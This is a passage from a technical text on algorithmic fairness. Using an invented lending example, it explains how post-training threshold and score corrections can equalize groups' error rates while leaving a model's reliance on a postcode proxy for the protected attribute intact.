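The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz add the condition that the model must use the proxy because it is associated with the protected attribute. This condition excludes cases like one of Tschantz's examples, a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele that is used to predict who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The test result is associated with race and strongly influences the prediction, so it meets the requirements of association and influence. Yet hardly anyone would call the prediction discriminatory, because the allele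 causes the disease and would predict it just as well if it were equally common in every race. The postcode in the lending example does meet the condition, since the model uses it only because it indicates the group.

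## Adjusting predictions after training

A lender that finds a gap between groups may be unable to retrain its model, for instance because a vendor owns it, but it can still change how it turns scores into decisions. Hardt and colleagues call the corrected decision $\tilde{Y}$ a derived predictor if it is computed only from the score R, the protected attribute A and randomness. $\tilde{Y}$ is then independent of the model's inputs X, given R and A, so two applicants from the same group with the same score have the same chance of approval, however much their applications differ.

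The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect past cases that the model did not train on, with each person's score and group. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, collect the labels too.
2. Work out what each possible threshold would do in each group: the approval rate and, with labels, the true and false positive rates.
3. Choose the criterion, the gap to tolerate, and the cost of each kind of mistake.
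4. Find the cheapest rule that meets the criterion.
5. Check the rule on a further sample, then apply it to new applicants.

At the last step, the lender needs each applicant's score and group, but not the inputs used to compute the score. Some laws restrict the use of group membership. The tuning requires only aggregate statistics, so an organisation could do it without exposing individual records, as Hardt and colleagues point out.

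Demographic parity does not need labels, because it compares only approval rates. The other two criteria depend on accurate labels. In the lending example, the officers' prejudice left group 1 with 250 favourable labels instead of 750. Adjusting predictions to meet these criteria cannot help the 500 people who lost favourable labels as a group, because the data record them as people who deserved refusal.

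### Correcting yes/no decisions

Sometimes the vendor supplies only a decision, $\hat{Y}$, and keeps the score to itself. A derived predictor then has four numbers to set, one for each combination of decision and group:

$$p_{\hat{y},a}=\Pr(\tilde{Y}=1\mid \hat{Y}=\hat{y},\,A=a).$$

If $p_{1,0}=0.9$, the lender turns one in ten of group 0's approvals into refusals, at random. If $p_{0,1}=0.2$, it turns one in five of group 1's refusals into approvals. The new true positive rate in group $a$ is

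$$\mathrm{TPR}'_a=p_{1,a}\,\mathrm{TPR}_a+p_{0,a}\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a),$$

and the false positive rate follows the same formula.

Each group's results can be plotted as a point on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Keeping the original decisions leaves the group at its starting point, refusing everyone moves it to (0, 0), approving everyone moves it to (1, 1), and reversing every decision moves it to a fourth point. By mixing these four policies, the lender can reach any point in the four-sided region between them, and no derived predictor can reach a point outside it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in both groups' regions. Equal opportunity requires only that they have the same true positive rate.

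Finding the best point is a linear programme, meaning that the cost and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns. The lender minimises

$$c_{FP}\Pr(\tilde{Y}=1,\,Y=0)+c_{FN}\Pr(\tilde{Y}=0,\,Y=1)$$

over the four probabilities, subject to $\mathrm{TPR}'_0=\mathrm{TPR}'_1$ and, for equalized odds, $\mathrm{FPR}'_0=\mathrm{FPR}'_1$. Here $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Standard software solves this at once. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write the programme out in full and note that several sets of probabilities can be equally good, so two implementations may treat the same applicant differently.

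Equalizing odds can reduce one group's approvals without helping the other. The invented lender's model starts with a false positive rate of 16% and a true positive rate of 48% in group 0, against 8% and 16% in group 1. If false positives and false negatives count equally, the solution with the fewest errors leaves group 1 unchanged. In group 0, the lender keeps only 29% of its approvals and approves 4% of the applicants it had refused, which cuts the number of loans from 400 to 140. Both groups end up with a true positive rate of 16% and a false positive rate of 8%. Raising group 1's rates instead would mean approving some of its 900 refused applicants at random, and only 210 of the 900 have the favourable label.

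### Correcting scores

A score carries more information than a decision, so the lender can do better with it. The basic tool is a separate threshold $t_a$ for each group. As the threshold falls, the lender approves more people, and both error-rate measures rise. The points

$$C_a(t)=\big(\Pr(R>t\mid Y=0,A=a),\ \Pr(R>t\mid Y=1,A=a)\big)$$

trace out the group's ROC curve on the same graph as before. (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a term from radar engineering.) A more informative score has a curve that bends further towards the top left corner, where the model approves everyone with the favourable label and nobody else.

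For equal opportunity, the lender picks a true positive rate and draws a horizontal line at that height. If both curves are continuous, the line crosses each of them, and the crossing points give the two thresholds. Demographic parity works the same way with approval rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports earlier proofs that no rule does better under these criteria than the best group thresholds.

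Equalized odds is harder because two numbers must match at once. One threshold per group achieves this only where the curves cross, and they may cross nowhere except at the two ends, where everyone gets the same answer. Hardt and colleagues therefore let chance choose between two thresholds, a lower one $t_{0,a}$ and a higher one $t_{1,a}$. The probability of approval becomes

$$\Pr(\tilde{Y}=1\mid R=r,\,A=a)=\begin{cases}0 & r<t_{0,a}\\ p_a & t_{0,a}\le r<t_{1,a}\\ 1 & r\ge t_{1,a}.\end{cases}$$

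Randomly choosing between two thresholds gives a group error rates on the straight line between the two corresponding points on its ROC curve. These lines fill the curve's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains it. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) searches this region of reachable error rates instead of searching over thresholds.

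The best common point lies on the upper-left boundary of the area that the groups' regions share. At each false positive rate, that boundary follows the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group whose scores predict worst limits how accurate decisions can be for every group. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using American credit scores from 2003 for four racial groups. Hispanic applicants had the lowest curve at the chosen point, so they kept a single threshold. White, Black and Asian applicants each got two thresholds, with a lottery for those who scored between them, which made decisions about these groups less accurate to match those for Hispanic applicants.

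### The adjustments in the lending example

The invented lender's scores take only three values. In group 0, 400 people score 0.8, 500 score 0.5 and 100 score 0.2. In group 1, the numbers are 100, 500 and 400. Depending on where it sets each group's threshold, the lender can approve 0%, 40%, 90% or 100% of group 0, and 0%, 10%, 60% or 100% of group 1. The two approval rates are therefore equal only if the lender approves everyone or no one.

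To reach demographic parity at group 0's current approval rate of 40%, the lender must approve 400 people in group 1. It already approves the 100 who score 0.8, so it draws 300 more at random from the 500 who score 0.5, giving each a 60% chance. Of those 500, 400 have a steady income and live in the disfavoured postcode, while 100 have no steady income and live in the favoured one. Both kinds of applicant have the same chance of approval because they have the same score.

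Equal opportunity at group 0's true positive rate of 48% requires fewer loans. In group 1, 250 people have the favourable label, so the lender must approve 120 of them. It already approves 40 and needs another 80 from the 170 who are in the pool at 0.5 with that label. It cannot identify those 170 when it decides, so it approves everyone in the pool with probability 80/170, or 8/17. That adds about 235 loans and raises group 1's approval rate to about 33.5%, while group 0's stays at 40%.

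The lender can achieve equalized odds by using this lottery in both groups. In each row below, the lender approves everyone who scores 0.8 and refuses everyone who scores 0.2. The last row assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same.

| Adjustment | Chance of approval at 0.5 (group 0 / group 1) | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 40% / 10% | 48% / 16% | 16% / 8% |
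| Demographic parity | 0 / 60% | 40% / 40% | 48% / 56.8% | 16% / 34.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 0 / 47.1% | 40% / 33.5% | 48% / 48% | 16% / 28.7% |
| Equalized odds | 32.1% / 67.9% | 56.1% / 43.9% | 62.1% / 62.1% | 37.9% / 37.9% |

With access to the scores, the lender can reach equalized odds without cutting group 0's loans from 400 to 140. It makes about 757 mistakes out of 2,000, compared with 920 when it had only yes/no decisions.

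All of these adjustments need a lottery because so many scores are tied. With finer scores, the lender could have found a threshold that approves exactly 400 people in group 1, and another that gives a true positive rate of 48%. Ties are common because many models sort people into a limited number of bands. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) gives a similar example with three kinds of people, in which the most accurate rule under demographic parity approves the middle kind with probability 7/10. Randomization is still necessary in that example if the organisation tolerates a gap smaller than about 17 percentage points.

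The common rate of 40% was also a choice. Raising group 1 to group 0's level takes 300 extra loans, which the lender may not be able to afford. If it can make only the 500 loans it makes now, parity means 250 for each group. Then 150 more people in group 1, who scored 0.5, get loans, and 150 people in group 0 who scored 0.8 lose theirs.

### Permitting a remaining gap

An organisation can also close the gap only partly. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, let it choose a largest permitted gap $r$ and require

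$$|\mathrm{TPR}'_a-\mathrm{TPR}'_b|\le r\quad\text{and}\quad|\mathrm{FPR}'_a-\mathrm{FPR}'_b|\le r$$

for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$. Under strict equalized odds, all groups share one point. Here each group has its own point, anywhere within the convex hull of its own ROC curve, provided that no two points are further apart than $r$ in either direction. The lowest-cost choice of points is again a linear programme, which Cruz and Hardt solve in a free software package called error-parity.

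Relaxing equalized odds slightly can remove the need for randomized decisions. In one of their illustrations, strict equalized odds places all but one group below its ROC curve, at points that only randomized decisions can reach. With a slack of $r=0.05$, every group returns to its own curve and the solution needs no randomization.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic offer a comparable option for demographic parity. Under their rule, the chance of approval rises linearly from 0 to 1 across a band of scores, rather than staying fixed between two thresholds. The organisation sets the tolerated gap and the width of the band. For the invented lender, tolerating a 10-point gap would mean 200 extra approvals in group 1 instead of 300, so each person in the pool would have a 40% chance.

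### Small groups and noisy thresholds

The rates so far have been exact, but real organisations estimate them from samples, and for small groups the estimates can be nearly useless. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six output corrections on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built a replica of the college's early warning system, which predicts at enrolment whether a student will complete the programme, and treated it as a vendor's product whose internals they could not access.

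The test data included 42 students whose gender the college had recorded as neither male nor female, or not at all. Among students who went on to succeed, the model correctly predicted success for 97% of the women and 93% of the men, but only 67% of this third group, which corresponds to 12 of 18 students. Three of the six corrections raised that figure to 72%, or one more student. Another correction, as McConvey and colleagues implemented it, predicts failure for everyone in a group with fewer than 20 members in the tuning data.

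Larger samples help more slowly than one might hope. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove that a rule tuned on $N$ fresh cases to a gap of at most $\epsilon$ will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, have a gap on the whole population of at most

$$\epsilon+8\sqrt{\frac{2\log(eN/2)}{N}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups. For two groups and 95% confidence, the extra terms come to 39 percentage points with 10,000 cases and about 5 points with a million. This is a worst-case bound, and actual results will usually be much better, but it offers an organisation with a few thousand records no useful assurance. *FaiREE* (2022) proposes a method with a fairness guarantee designed for limited samples, after observing that earlier post-processing algorithms perform poorly on them.

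Narla examined how noise affects the threshold optimizer in Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, across eight evaluations ranging from bail risk to farm loans. Where groups' approval rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. It also narrowed the gap in the other five when Narla either set a minimum group size or tuned the thresholds on held-out data instead of the model's own training data. A model tends to look more accurate on cases it has already seen, so thresholds that suit those cases may not suit new ones. Where the gap had been under 5 points, the tool widened it in 3 of 4 combinations. This is a small sample, but it suggests that an organisation with a gap that small should leave its thresholds alone.

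### Corrections aimed at the wrong group

Correction software also needs a way to identify the disadvantaged group. Two of the six corrections McConvey and colleagues implemented treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group at the college, yet the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the two corrections changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 96%. When the researchers instead set the other correction to favour the group with the lower rate, the gap shrank from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6.

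A prediction of success may not be the favourable outcome here. Advisors offer help to students whom the system flags as likely to fail, so no advisor contacts a struggling student who is predicted to succeed. The correction that came closest to demographic parity did so by aiming for a 50% rate in every group, which would have flagged about half of all students. The college could support only about 8% to 25%. With 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have had about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

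### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold that equalizes the groups this year may not do so next year. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that, for one common kind of change, whether it does depends on the fairness criterion. In this kind of change, the share of favourable labels within a group, $\pi_a$, may change, but the distribution of features among people in that group with a given label stays the same. The group's true and false positive rates then stay fixed, so a rule that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds continues to satisfy it.

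Approval rates do move, because they mix the two:

$$\Pr(\tilde{Y}=1\mid A=a)=\pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a.$$

After the parity adjustment, the invented lender's approval rate in group 1 is 0.25 × 56.8% + 0.75 × 34.4% = 40%. If the share of favourable labels in group 1 rose to one half, the same rule would approve 45.6% of the group, and a 5.6-point gap would open in the other direction. Asiaee and Aryan prove that no informative rule can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change unless the shifts in the two groups exactly offset each other. They propose estimating the new shares from recent unlabelled applications and resetting the thresholds.

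None of this protects equalized odds against other kinds of change. If a recession makes income a poorer guide to repayment, the features of people with the same label change, and every fairness criterion can fail. Narla recommends continuous monitoring and tests an alarm that adds up small excesses in the gap over time, though only on simulated drift.

### Wrong information about group membership

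Many organisations don't record race and have to estimate it. Awasthi and colleagues study a lender that tunes an equalized-odds adjustment on records that put some applicants in the wrong group, but knows each applicant's true group when it decides. They prove that the adjustment will not widen either error-rate gap if two conditions hold. Among people with the same label and true group, errors in the recorded group must be unrelated to the model's prediction. Within each label, the fractions of the two groups that are recorded wrongly must also add up to no more than 1, which any reasonable estimate achieves.

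Random errors of this sort make the groups look more alike than they are, so the lender corrects too little. In the lending example under demographic parity, if one in five group records were wrong at random, the approval rates would appear to be 34% and 16%, not 40% and 10%. To close that apparent gap of 18 points, the lender would give group 1's pool a 36% chance of approval. The group's true approval rate would rise to 28%, still 12 points below the other group's 40%.

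The first condition is the main concern. According to Awasthi and colleagues, a lender plausibly satisfies it by estimating race from surnames and predicting repayment from income. A lender that estimates race from addresses and scores applicants on their postcodes violates it, because the postcode affects both the error in the race estimate and the repayment prediction. The guarantee then no longer holds, and Awasthi and colleagues construct cases in which a moderate violation leaves the adjusted decisions more biased than the original ones.

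### Equal scores, different answers

Group thresholds by design treat people with the same score differently if they belong to different groups, and whether this is acceptable is a legal and moral question. Randomized thresholds also treat people differently within a group. In the credit data of Small and colleagues, a white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default, while one with a score of 24.5 had no chance. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, a probability that no white applicant could get.

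Randomness also creates administrative problems. Narla found that Fairlearn's tool gave different results on identical runs, even with the models' own random settings fixed, until the study also fixed the seed for the tool's randomization. A lender that didn't fix this seed could refuse an application one day and approve it unchanged the next.

Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery with a curve, so that the chance of approval rises smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. The applicant at 49.5 is then between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the applicant at 25, depending on the curve, with almost no change in accuracy or in equalized odds. This helps only where scores differ. The invented lender's 500 applicants in group 1 all score exactly 0.5, so any function of the score gives them all the same chance. The lender would need information beyond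 the score to put the 400 with a steady income ahead of the 100 without one.

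## Why proxy reliance survives the adjustment

After each of the adjustments above, the lender's score is still $0.5+0.3M-0.3P$. A derived predictor can treat the same score differently in each group, but it has no information about how $M$ and $P$ produced an applicant's score.

### The argument

Write $r(m,p)$ for the score of someone with legitimate input $m$ and proxy value $p$, and $g_a(R)$ for the chance of approval that the adjustment gives to a score R in group $a$. Moving an applicant from the favoured postcode to the disfavoured one, with income and group held fixed, changes the chance of approval by

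$$\Delta_a(m)=g_a\big(r(m,1)\big)-g_a\big(r(m,0)\big).$$

This is zero only if $g_a$ gives the same chance at both scores. The two scores are 0.5 and 0.8 for an applicant with a steady income, and 0.2 and 0.5 for one without. Both pairs contain 0.5, so removing the postcode's effect for everyone requires $g_a(0.8)=g_a(0.5)=g_a(0.2)$. Everyone in the group then has the same chance of a loan, with or without a steady income, and the score no longer affects who in the group gets one.

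Short of that, the lender can weaken the postcode only by weakening income along with it. A steady income adds 0.3 to the score and the disfavoured postcode subtracts 0.3, so an applicant who gains both ends up where they started, whatever $g_a$ is. With continuous inputs and a smooth $g$, the same point follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{g'(r)\;\partial r/\partial p}{g'(r)\;\partial r/\partial m}=\frac{\partial r/\partial p}{\partial r/\partial m}.$$

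The factor $g'(r)$ cancels wherever it isn't zero, so every derived predictor trades off the proxy against the legitimate input at the same rate as the model.

### Who gets the loans after parity

The adjustment for demographic parity at 40% gives these chances of approval:

| Steady income (M) | Postcode (P) | Group 0: applicants | Group 0: before / after | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: before / after |
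|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 100% / 100% | 100 | 100% / 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0% / 0% | 400 | 0% / 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0% / 0% | 100 | 0% / 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0% / 0% | 400 | 0% / 0% |

Nothing changes in group 0, so the lender still refuses all 100 steady earners in the disfavoured postcode. It could approve them by lowering group 0's threshold, but it would then also approve 400 people who have the same score and no steady income.

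In group 1, steady earners have a 60% chance of approval in the disfavoured postcode and a 100% chance outside it. The adjustment has also created a new postcode effect. The original model refused everyone without a steady income, wherever they lived, but those in group 1 now have a 60% chance of approval outside the disfavoured postcode and no chance in it.

The disfavoured postcode therefore lowers the chance of approval by 40 percentage points for group 1's steady earners and by 60 for everyone else in the group, an average of 50. Before the adjustment, the reductions were 100 and 0, which also average 50. The adjustment cannot change the average because the two effects add up to $g_a(0.8)-g_a(0.2)$, and the value at 0.5 cancels. The same holds in both groups for the equal opportunity and equalized odds adjustments, which also approve everyone at 0.8 and refuse everyone at 0.2.

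If group 1 had group 0's postcodes, with only 20% of its members in the disfavoured one, the adjusted rule would approve 70% of them instead of 40%. Group 1's actual postcodes therefore still lower its approval rate by 30 percentage points, as they did before the adjustment. The lottery closes the gap between the groups by raising group 1's rate by 30 points on the basis of group membership. The two effects cancel in the total, but they fall on different people.

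*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) looked for offsetting effects of this kind in the COMPAS data on reoffending. It divides a gap between groups into a direct effect of race, an indirect effect through variables that race influences, and a spurious part from shared causes. It compared three corrections aimed at demographic parity: reweighing the training examples, constrained training, and separate thresholds for each group on a finished model's scores. All three reduced the gap substantially, but none reduced every part of it to zero.

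### The order within each group

Group thresholds, and lotteries between two thresholds, never give someone with a lower score a better chance than someone in the same group with a higher score. They therefore keep the model's ranking within each group, and that ranking depends partly on postcode. The model gave people with a steady income in the disfavoured postcode the same score as people with no steady income in a favoured postcode.

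In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured how much seven corrections change a model's ranking on five datasets. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of people and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Tau was 1 throughout for the three post-processing methods, because these methods leave the scores alone. (The yes/no correction for equalized odds can still favour someone over a higher-scoring member of the same group, but only through a random draw that ignores the reasons for their scores.) For the two methods that changed training, tau on the Adult census data was 0.73 and 0.64.

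Changing the ranking does not necessarily improve it. On a set of law school records, one of the training methods came close to reversing the order, with a tau of −0.76. Goethals and colleagues give a condition for when reranking makes sense. They suppose that each person has a fair probability of receiving the favourable label, which the biased data distort. Group thresholds can then reproduce every optimal decision under the fair probabilities if and only if, within each group, a person with a lower fair probability than another also has a lower score.

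In their example, women receive 90% of the score of men with the same education. The women are ranked correctly among themselves, so setting their threshold at 90% of the men's fully corrects the decisions, and reranking anyone would only add errors. The invented lender fails the condition. If the fair chance is the one the officers gave to group 0, $0.6+0.3M$, then it is 90% for a steady earner in the disfavoured postcode and 60% for someone without a steady income in the favoured postcode, yet both score 0.5.

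In practice, the data do not show what each person's fair chance would be. Someone has to decide that the postcode should not count, and that judgement about the input cannot be derived from the scores alone.

### When thresholds do remove the proxy

Adjusting predictions can sometimes remove proxy reliance. To do so, a rule that never favours a lower score must treat all scores between each applicant's two possible scores, $r(m,0)$ and $r(m,1)$, the same. In the lending example, these ranges are 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8, which meet at 0.5, so the rule would have to treat every applicant the same. If there were a gap between the ranges, a threshold inside it would give decisions that don't depend on the proxy.

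Suppose the model had subtracted only 0.1 for the disfavoured postcode. The four scores would be 0.8 and 0.7 for steady earners and 0.5 and 0.4 for everyone else. A threshold of 0.6 then approves all steady earners and nobody else. The postcode still affects the score but not the decision. An auditor can check whether the postcode affects decisions by counting how many applicants cross their group's threshold when rescored with the other postcode. With a finely graded input such as income in dollars, some applicants will usually be close enough to any threshold for the postcode to move them across it.

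If the model had subtracted 0.4, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.4 for steady earners and 0.5 and 0.1 for the rest. Each score would then identify one kind of applicant, so a lender could also remove the postcode's effect by approving people at 0.8 and 0.4 and refusing those at 0.5 and 0.1. This rule is a derived predictor. But only someone who already knew which inputs produced which score would write it, and it would be hard to explain to the applicants at 0.5.

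The more important exception is a proxy that coincides with the protected attribute. Suppose everyone in group 1 lived in the disfavoured postcode and nobody in group 0 did. The group-blind model would learn $0.6+0.3M-0.5P$, which gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 and 0.1 in group 1. Thresholds of 0.75 for group 0 and 0.25 for group 1 would then approve exactly the steady earners. Likewise, for the profiling score $A+X_2$ of Hardt and colleagues, raising each group's threshold by its value of $A$ leaves a decision based on $X_2$ alone.

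Even here, an audit that used invented applications could report a problem. An application marked as group 1 but with the favoured postcode would score at least 0.6 and exceed the threshold of 0.25, with or without a steady income. No real applicant has that combination, so the cancellation holds for everyone who applies.

A lender that never deleted A could achieve the same cancellation. Its model would learn the officers' own rule, $0.6+0.3M-0.5A$, with no weight on the postcode, and the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25 would again approve exactly the steady earners. Deleting A moved the officers' prejudice onto the postcode, where group thresholds cannot remove it. Group thresholds require A anyway, so a lender that may use A only when setting them still uses A and is left with a model that relies on the postcode.

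Most proxies only partly coincide with group membership. In the lending example, 36% of the postcode's variance lies between the groups, and a shift in one group's scores can cancel that part. The other 64% lies within the groups, which the shift leaves in place. If 99% of each group lived in its typical postcode, only 4% of the variance would lie within groups, but its effect would fall entirely on the few people who live elsewhere. A member of group 0 in the disfavoured postcode would bear the full penalty without the compensation that group 1 receives.

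### Corrections that use the applicant's features

This argument is about derived predictors. It does not apply to a post-training correction that also uses the rest of the application, because such a correction can treat two people with the same score differently.

Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, leave the finished model $f$ alone and add a second function of the inputs to its output:

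$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f(x)+T(x).$$

The correction $T$ is trained to change the original predictions as little as possible while reducing a penalty on the gap between groups. Training requires the protected attribute for some past cases, but the system doesn't need it when making decisions. For generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the objective for this correction provably equals, up to a constant, the objective for training a model from scratch with the same penalty, so both procedures have the same solution. In experiments, a linear correction to a neural network achieved the same trade-off between fairness and error as full retraining, and tracing that trade-off on the Adult dataset for one penalty took 12 minutes instead of 85.

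Țifrea and colleagues also examined which inputs their correction used. Among people of the same gender in the Adult dataset, the correction correlated with marital status and relationship, a field whose values include "husband" and "wife". A correction computed from gender alone would show no such correlation. They consider the use of these inputs an advantage because both help to predict income. But both also indicate gender, and the correlation does not show whether the correction offsets the model's reliance on them or adds to it.

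An adjustment can both equalize the groups' average scores and remove the reliance on postcode. In the lending example, the smallest correction that equalizes the averages, measured by mean squared change, is $T=0.3P-0.15$. It cancels the postcode exactly and leaves a score of $0.35+0.3M$. With the threshold still at 0.6, the lender approves every steady earner, and they make up half of each group.

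Now take an invented credit union whose officers were not prejudiced. They approved with probability $0.5+0.3M$, whatever the applicant's group or postcode, and the model learned exactly that. The postcodes are distributed as before, but 80% of group 0 has a steady income and only 20% of group 1, and income and postcode are again independent within each group. With a threshold of 0.6, the credit union approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The smallest correction that equalizes average scores is now $T=0.15P-0.15M$, which gives

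$$R=0.5+0.15M+0.15P.$$

In the corrected score, living in the disfavoured postcode counts as much in an applicant's favour as having a steady income. Approval rates are equal, at 84%, but the model now relies on the postcode, which it did not use before.

| Steady income (M) | Postcode (P) | Lender: before / after | Credit union: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | approve / approve | approve / approve |
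| 1 | 1 | refuse / approve | approve / approve |
| 0 | 0 | refuse / refuse | refuse / refuse |
| 0 | 1 | refuse / refuse | refuse / approve |

Group thresholds could not have made the credit union's decisions depend on postcode, because they use only the score and the group, and the score does not include the postcode.

These corrections have no group label at decision time, so they can raise one group's scores only by rewarding inputs that are common in that group. The reward offsets the penalty if the model penalizes the proxy, but introduces a new dependence if the model does not use the proxy.

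### Three other designs

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, also add an offset computed from the inputs. Their penalty comes from an adversary, a second model that tries to guess the group from the adjusted score. For linear regression with a convex penalty, they prove that the adjusted model coincides with one trained against the adversary from the start. With boosted decision trees on three datasets, the two approaches differed in accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points when both had roughly equalized the groups' rates of favourable predictions. (They call this target equalized odds, but the ratio they report measures demographic parity.)

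This design is useful to an auditor because the system produces the original prediction and the offset separately for each person. The auditor could compare offsets between postcodes, among otherwise similar applicants, to see whether the correction was cancelling the proxy's effect or rewarding the proxy.

*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the score by multiplying instead of adding. The method converts the score $R$ to its logit, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, multiplies that by a factor computed from the inputs, and converts the result back. One penalty keeps the factor close to 1, and another comes from an adversary. On law school and COMPAS data, the method changed fewer predictions than competing methods at similar levels of accuracy and fairness.

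A correction that changes few predictions is convenient for a company whose experts have already approved the model, but it limits how much proxy reliance can be removed. The postcode's effect on a person is the difference between two predictions, so it stays the same if the correction changes neither. The multiplicative form also cannot change a score of 0.5, because the logit is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. In the lending example, this method could therefore do nothing for the steady earners in the disfavoured postcode. Di Gennaro and colleagues fit a small decision tree to predict whose decisions changed, and an auditor could usefully check whether the tree splits on the postcode.

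Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate way to meet a group criterion without a group label at decision time. For demographic parity, they compute a "bias score" for each applicant:

$$s(x)=\frac{2\hat{Y}-1}{2\Pr(Y=\hat{Y}\mid x)-1}\left[\frac{\Pr(A=0\mid x)}{\Pr(A=0)}-\frac{\Pr(A=1\mid x)}{\Pr(A=1)}\right].$$

If the original decisions favour group 0, the score $s(x)$ compares how much reversing a decision would narrow the gap with how much it would reduce accuracy. The rule reverses every decision whose score is above a cut-off tuned on past cases.

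In the lending example, reversing a refusal at 0.5 doesn't change expected accuracy, because either label is equally likely. The steady earners at 0.5 live in the disfavoured postcode and have an 80% chance of belonging to group 1, so approving them narrows the gap. The other applicants at 0.5 have an 80% chance of belonging to group 0, so approving them would widen it. The rule approves the steady earners and refuses the others, which again gives parity and removes the postcode's effect. At the credit union, the rule approves people without a steady income if they live in the disfavoured postcode and refuses them otherwise.

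Chen and colleagues point out that their rule becomes ordinary group thresholds when the inputs reveal the group exactly. The rule performs worse if the inputs are a poor guide to the group. On COMPAS, which has only 5,278 records, it did worse than a method that used the true group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) likewise found that corrections with access to the protected attribute usually achieved more fairness, because they didn't have to predict it.

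A lender might guess each applicant's most likely group and apply that group's threshold. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that predictions can be independent of the guessed group and still depend on the true one. If the guess is based on postcode, the threshold is too, so postcode affects the decision in a second way.

### The aim of the correction

Access to the features makes it possible to remove the proxy, but a gap penalty does not reward removing it. A proof by Hardt and colleagues shows why. It starts with any decision rule that meets a criterion computed only from label, group and decision. It then replaces each applicant's inputs with those of a random person who has the same score and belongs to the same group, and applies the rule to them. The resulting rule is a derived predictor, meaning that it depends only on an applicant's score and group. If the score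 is the best prediction from all the inputs and group membership, the inputs carry no further information about the label, so the new rule has the same error and approval rates as the original.

With such a score, neither features nor retraining can improve on a derived predictor if the only aim is to close a group gap with as few errors as possible. The invented lender's score does not qualify because its model did not use A, so income still helps to predict the label among applicants from the same group who score 0.5. The swap also shows that the criterion does not depend on which of two people with equal scores gets the loan, even if one has that score only because of a postcode.

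Moving the correction into training does not change this. For linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that the most accurate linear predictor with no gap in average predictions between groups almost never has zero direct, indirect and spurious effects. Those effects do vanish if the developer constrains them directly during training.

A correction after training can instead aim to remove the model's direct dependence on the protected attribute, A. *CAFP* (2026) does this by submitting each application to the finished model twice, once with A flipped, and averaging the two predictions. This would not change the invented lender's scores, because its model does not receive A. Flipping the postcode and averaging would give every steady earner a score of 0.65 and everyone else 0.35, without retraining.

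The proof in *FRAPPÉ* also holds for any penalty, although Țifrea and colleagues tested only group criteria. A lender could penalize the postcode's effect directly, by replacing the gap penalty with

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{fair}}(M,1)-f_{\text{fair}}(M,0))^2\big].$$

With a large $\lambda$, the lender's score becomes $0.35+0.3M$, as it did under the gap penalty. The credit union's score doesn't change, because the postcode already had no effect on it, so its gap of 60 percentage points remains.

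## Training a model to close the group gap

Developers usually apply a gap penalty during the model's initial training. They compute it using the protected attribute, A, of past applicants, but the finished model never receives A. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods "disparate learning processes". These methods are appealing because they bring the groups' approval rates closer together while giving two applicants with identical inputs the same answer, whatever their group.

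### Penalties, constraints and repeated training

An approval rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so most small adjustments to a model leave it exactly where it was. Training works by small adjustments and needs a smoother target, usually the difference in average scores. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, train neural networks to minimise

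$$\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}\sigma(f(x_i))-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}\sigma(f(x_i))\right)^2,$$

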